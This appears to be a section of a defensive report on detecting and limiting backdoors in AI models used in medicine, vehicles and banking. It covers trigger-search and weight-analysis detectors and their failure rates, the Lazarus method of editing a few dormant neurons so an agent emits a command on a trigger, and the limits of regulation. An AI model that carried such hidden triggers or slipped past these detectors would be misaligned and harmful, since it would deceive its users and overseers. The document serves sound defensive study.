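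## Would testing, approval and monitoring catch a backdoor?

Testing, approval and monitoring probably wouldn't catch a backdoor reliably. Ordinary accuracy tests use inputs without the trigger, so they don't activate the backdoor. Specialised detection tools work best with the training data or a trusted copy of the original model, and a hospital, carmaker or bank often has neither. Different checks expose different kinds of backdoor, so it matters which checks an organisation carries out at each stage of a model's life.

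### Checking the supplier and the data

A buyer can first use a checksum or digital signature to confirm that a model is the one its developer released, though the developer's own file may already contain a backdoor. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, recommend signed records of a model's origin and later changes, but warn that these show who signed a model and not whether it is safe. (This is a Microsoft team, not the one that surveyed attacks on financial AI.)

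Malware scans don't detect backdoors in a model's weights. This includes the scan Microsoft runs on the most prominent models in Foundry, its platform for deploying AI.

Developers can also inspect the training data. One method, which doesn't require them to know the trigger in advance, groups examples that share a label by how they activate the trained network's neurons. In the *BadNets* data, genuine speed-limit signs should form one group and the relabelled stop signs another, and a person looking at the smaller group would see the stickers.

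Buyers can rarely check the training data themselves. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) realistically assumes that someone who downloads a model can neither inspect its training data nor compare the model with the original weights. Even a developer may see only part of the data when several hospitals contribute to it. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe can hinder the comparisons across patients and institutions that would reveal a poisoning campaign. Checking the training data also can't reveal a backdoor that an attacker added by editing the weights directly.

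### Searching for the trigger

The largest public effort to detect backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to a possible trigger, while weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's numerical weights without running it.

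For an image classifier, trigger inversion takes each possible label $t$ in turn and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model give that label to almost any image:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_x L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ is a penalty for any answer other than $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. A network without a backdoor should need changes all over the picture before it reads every sign as a speed-limit sign. If a few yellow pixels are enough, the network may have a backdoor.

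Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, although it needs a lot of computing power. The triggers it recovers can be hard to interpret. One TrojAI team built a tool that redraws them as recognisable pictures, and survey participants tried to identify each picture from a list of eight options. Of the participants, 92% identified a clownfish, but only 5% identified a texture of elephant skin, fewer than would have done so by guessing.

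Text is much harder to search for triggers. A modern language model often has a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shorten the search, based on the finding that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and sometimes repeat them.

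The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects the model's output under 510 different settings. It then picks out recurring fragments and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model give almost no weight to the rest of the prompt, assign unusually high probability to its next words, and depart from its normal answer. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In one small model, a single token worked about half the time.

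Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Two earlier tools did worse on these models than in their original papers, which is a reason to expect Microsoft's figures to fall when others test the scanner.

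The tests of this method covered models with at most 14 billion parameters and triggers that were mainly fixed strings. A trigger such as a patient's diagnosis, which doctors can express in many ways, could be much harder to recover. If somebody had edited the weights directly, the model might have no poisoned examples to repeat.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of backdoors in *ToxScreen*, building about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender could read the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no trusted original model. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger, but they found other strings that made the model misbehave and would also work as jailbreaks.

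Trying candidate tokens one by one recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had included the real trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates, so a defender could recognise the trigger after trying it but might not think to try it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also found that some backdoored models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which is a useful warning sign.

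### Inspecting the weights

Weight analysis is fast, and in TrojAI it worked best on small models when the detector was trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. It got worse as models grew, because the traces of a backdoor became too faint among so many weights.

The programme's results also show that detectors with perfect scores can do badly on weaker backdoors. In one round with language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors of four teams separated the backdoored models from the clean ones without a mistake. When evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models that included weaker backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result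 is worrying because a vendor who wants to favour a drug slightly doesn't need a backdoor that works every time.

Detectors from TrojAI tended to fit the particular models in each round, and a technique that worked on images often failed on language. Combining detectors from different teams helped. The programme didn't cover speech models, AI agents or the largest language models, so it offers little direct evidence about the systems that a bank might now allow to make payments.

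The Microsoft study describes Lazarus, a method for planting backdoors in AI agents. Many neurons in a language model are nearly dormant, and removing one barely changes what the model writes. Lazarus rewrites a few of these neurons so that they stay inactive until the trigger appears, then force the model to write a short command. In a model with 8 billion parameters, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer produced the command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. In a 27-billion-parameter model, a similar edit worked in up to 83.7% of cases for one type of trigger. Most of these tests used recorded sessions, not agents acting freely, and the planted command only printed a harmless message.

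Ordinary tests would barely have revealed the edit. On a 2026 mathematics competition, the clean 27-billion-parameter model solved 65.8% of problems on the first try, and an edited version solved 65.4%. On 88 tasks that involve typing commands, the score fell from 41 to 37. Someone with the original model might investigate that drop, but a buyer with only the edited version would have nothing to compare it with.

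The team then tried to detect the edits without the original model. They gave two commercial AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to two hours to inspect each suspect model. They also built a detector that looks for neurons with unusually large weights or weights that strongly favour one token.

| Detector | Edited models detected | Edited models declared clean | Clean models wrongly flagged |
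|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 | 2 of 103 |
| Purpose-built detector | 32 of 35 | 3 | 3 of 31 |

In the cases missing from the table, the AI models either reached no verdict or correctly judged a model clean. Astra never declared any model clean, so a hospital couldn't treat its lack of an alarm as approval. The purpose-built detector looks better, but it was trained on models closely related to those in its test, all edited by the same method. It might miss a different kind of edit.

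False alarms would also be a problem for anyone scanning a public library. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is backdoored. The share of the detector's alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{0.914\times 0.001}{0.914\times 0.001+0.097\times 0.999}\approx 0.9\%$$

More than 99 alarms in 100 would be false, so an alarm would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

A comparison with the original is much more informative. For each neuron $i$, an auditor can measure how far its weights $w_i$ have moved from the original weights $w_i^0$:

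$$d_i=\lVert w_i-w_i^0\rVert$$

Legitimate fine-tuning changes many neurons slightly, so the values of $d_i$ are spread fairly evenly, whereas a Lazarus edit changes a few neurons a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original. His reasoning is sound for this type of edit, but the success rates in the table come from scans without the original, so they don't show how much the comparison would improve detection.

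The comparison works less well for backdoors from poisoned data, because training can spread them across many weights. It is useless if the original already contains the backdoor.

### Validation

Before relying on a model, a hospital may test it on its own patients, a carmaker on a test track and a bank on past loans. These tests can find poor performance that the vendor's figures didn't show. To find a backdoor, the testers would also have to change features that shouldn't matter, such as a scanner's marker, an object beside the road or the last digits of a loan amount, and see whether the model's answer changes. That could catch a simple trigger, but testers can't try every feature or every combination of features.

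Some published backdoors, such as BadBone, pass current scanners, so a clean scan of a downloaded model is weak evidence that a vendor's adapted version has no backdoor. The final version needs to be tested together with the software around it, and tested again after each update.

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Two Sigma took more than four years to address weaknesses its staff had recognised.

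### What the rules require

None of the main rules for medical devices, vehicles and banks explicitly requires a search for backdoors in a model's weights, though the EU's AI Act comes closest.

In the United States, the maker of an internet-connectable medical device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the device's software components, called a software bill of materials. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to comply and covers subjects including threat modelling, security testing and logging. Its recommendations aren't binding, and none of its headings refers to machine-learning models. A bill of materials could help a hospital identify products that use a public model later found to be backdoored, but it doesn't describe what a model's weights do.

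A separate FDA draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, goes further and names data poisoning among the risks that makers of connected devices should address when they apply for approval, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*. The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and marked it "Not for Implementation". MedTech Dive reports that the head of the agency's device centre plans to issue a final version, but the FDA put it on the lower-priority B-list of its planned guidance. The consultancy Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft in late October 2026.

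FDA reviewers already ask about poisoning. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in such questions, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. The questions should make vendors document their data better, but reading a vendor's account of its controls doesn't test the model for a trigger. Abtahi and colleagues say that approval processes rarely require tests against deliberate attacks.

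A model can also change after approval. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that a maker can get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then make them without a new application. This lets the maker repair a fault quickly, but an altered model can then reach hospitals without another FDA review, so the tests in the plan have to catch any tampering.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The requirement covers backdoors, but it doesn't prescribe a scan or specify how good detection must be. It was due to take effect in August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a law amending the Act, delays it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in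 regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act has important gaps for these sectors. It exempts fraud detection from the high-risk category that covers credit scoring, and Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval system. The article's security requirement covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system. A vendor that hides behaviour in its own product is not a third party, though it would probably break other rules. The vendor also prepares much of the evidence of compliance.

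UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and to monitor for attacks. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation's list of threats includes staff abusing their access, and software corrupted before a working update system delivers it. A backdoored lane detector would fit that description, but the regulation doesn't specify how to look for one. The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155, and its federal advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

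US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. They still expect banks to validate models, have people other than the developers challenge them, and compare predictions with later results. The new guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators considered too new and fast-changing. The usual checks are designed to find unintentional problems, such as a model that no longer fits the economy, and a skilled validator could apply them without encountering a backdoor's trigger.

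The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for financial firms since January 2025, covers technology risk in general. It requires firms to test their systems, report major incidents and control their suppliers, and the most important firms must undergo simulated attacks at least every three years. A simulated attack could show whether an intruder can replace a firm's fraud-detection model, but it wouldn't show whether the existing model has a backdoor unless the testers looked for one.

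### Watching the model in use

Once a model is running, its owner can compare its answers with those of other models. Abtahi and colleagues propose that hospitals do this, for example by running an X-ray model alongside its older versions and other vendors' models and having radiologists review cases where the models disagree. Disagreement with an older version could reveal a backdoor that came with an update, and disagreement with another vendor's model could reveal one that was there from the start. They acknowledge that nobody has validated these arrangements or assessed their cost.

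Two models often disagree for innocent reasons, so disagreements caused by a backdoor are hard to notice. Suppose a screening programme examines 100,000 people a year and its two models disagree on 5% of them. If a backdoor makes one model miss 27 cancers that the other detects, it causes only about 1 in 190 disagreements, and people may not see a pattern. But if a radiologist examines every disagreement, most of the 27 patients still get the right diagnosis. Comparing models can therefore protect patients even if nobody finds the backdoor. The main weakness of this method is that two products may be built on the same public model and fail on the same cases.

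Monitoring an AI agent can be more direct, because its harmful acts are often more obvious than biased advice or a slightly too generous loan. In Microsoft's example, an agent asked to fix a program would download a script from an unknown address. A log of the agent's commands, file changes and network connections would show the download, and an automatic rule could block it.

Monitoring of cars should include near misses. If a driver or another safeguard keeps correcting the lane detector at the same place, the manufacturer can investigate before anyone is hurt. To do that, it needs the camera images from those moments as well as a count of how often the driver took the wheel.

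### After a missed tumour, a crash or a bad loan

When something goes wrong, investigators should first run the same input through the same version of the model. If the error doesn't recur, they may have the wrong version, or somebody may have altered the input or the output. If it does, they can try earlier versions to find out when the error began, then remove suspicious features from the input one at a time. They might cover the scanner's marker in an image where the model missed a tumour, or edit the traffic cones out of the images recorded in a crash.

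An error that depends on one marker may still come from an accidental shortcut. TrojAI's researchers found that clean models often learn these, for example by associating cows with grass, and that they often set off false alarms. The problem for investigators is easiest to see in the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid E)}{P(\text{accident}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{planted})}{P(E\mid\text{accident})}$$

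If accidental shortcuts are 1,000 times as common as planted ones, then to be confident of sabotage, investigators need evidence that is much more than 1,000 times as likely under sabotage as under an accident. An error that follows a marker is about equally likely under both, so it hardly changes the odds. Large changes to seven neurons would change the odds a lot if no recorded training run explained those changes.

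Tanveer (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a forensic examination of a suspect language model can recover readable evidence of the planted output, even without the original model. A recovered command that contacts an unknown server would be strong evidence of intent, but a preference for one drug would not, because the model could have learned it from ordinary medical articles.

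The necessary records are usually in several hands.

| Evidence | What it could establish | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact scan, camera images or application | Whether the error recurs, and which feature causes it | The hospital, carmaker or lender |
| The model's weights, and every earlier version | When the behaviour appeared, and whether the live model was the approved one | The vendor, or whoever runs the model |
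| Training data and labels | Whether somebody added mislabelled examples | The vendor and its suppliers |
| Records of logins and changes | Who could have made the change | The vendor and its cloud provider |
| What the doctor, driver or loan officer saw and did | Why no later check stopped the error | The hospital, carmaker or lender |

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties start, vendors and users of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, and vendors will have to keep technical documentation for ten years. Six months is too short for a missed tumour that comes to light two years later, so a hospital would have to choose a longer period. The Act doesn't explicitly require every log to contain the scan itself. After a serious incident, the vendor must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the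 investigation, which should stop it from quietly replacing the model.

US device makers must keep quality records for at least the device's expected lifetime or two years, whichever is longer. These records describe how the company designed and tested the product, but they don't necessarily include the training images or every set of weights.

Regulation 155 requires vehicles to support forensic analysis of cyberattacks. A related UN rule for automated lane keeping requires a recorder that stores when the system was switched on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it made an emergency manoeuvre. These records could show whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash, but investigators would also need the images and the model version to find out why the model detected a left-hand bend.

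US lenders generally have to keep consumer loan applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. Investigators can therefore see what the model was given, and a lender that also keeps each version of its model can rerun the decision. The EU's DORA requires financial firms to record technology incidents and review the causes of major ones, but a single bad loan wouldn't count as an incident until somebody suspected tampering.

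Contracts can fill some of these gaps. A hospital or bank can require its vendor to store every released version of a model and its training records with an independent party, and to hand them over after an incident. The buyer should get these terms before the purchase, because a vendor under suspicion has little reason to agree.

### Limiting harm from a backdoor nobody has found

Narrow permissions are the most effective protection for AI agents. In the Lazarus attack, a few neurons can produce only a short command, but that command can download a script that does anything the agent is allowed to do. The size of the edit is therefore a poor guide to the possible damage. Microsoft advises running the agent's code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. If the agent can't reach unknown addresses, it can't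 download the script. Similarly, a hospital's note-writing assistant doesn't need permission to order drugs, and a bank's customer assistant could prepare a payment without being able to send it.

Independent second checks are useful when the model has to influence an important decision. The simplest checks are often the most independent, because fixed rules aren't derived from the poisoned data and the trigger doesn't affect them. Examples are a list of dangerous drug combinations, a cap on the size of a trade and a limit on how sharply a car can steer, though such rules catch only the errors that somebody anticipated.

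Staged updates reduce the number of people exposed to a new model before its faults appear. Suppose a carmaker has 3,000 cars to update, and each meets a trigger, such as a type of roadside object, once every 100 days. As in the earlier fleet estimate, the backdoor causes the system to detect a false lane 60% of the time, and the safeguards fail to correct one error in ten. If all the cars receive the update at once, the expected numbers over two weeks are about 252 false lanes and 25 dangerous events. If only 30 cars receive it, they are about 2.5 and 0.25.

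With 30 cars, the chance of a dangerous event in that time is only about 22%, but the chance of at least one false lane is 92%. The trial is therefore much more likely to reveal the problem if the manufacturer examines corrected errors as well as crashes. Staging wouldn't help against a date trigger set for the following year, because the backdoor would stay inactive in all 30 cars.

Withdrawing a suspect model quickly limits the harm and doesn't require proof of sabotage. A hospital can return to an older version, but if the backdoor came from the vendor's original training data, that version may have it too. A different vendor's model or a practised manual procedure is safer. A robotaxi operator has to take cars out of service without leaving them in traffic, for instance by letting each one finish its trip and return to the depot.

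Replacing a suspect model is generally safer than repairing it. Retraining nearly removed the voice backdoor from Whisper but often left it in Qwen. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

Switching off the model doesn't help people it has already harmed. To recall patients or reconsider refused loans, the organisation needs a record of which version handled each case.
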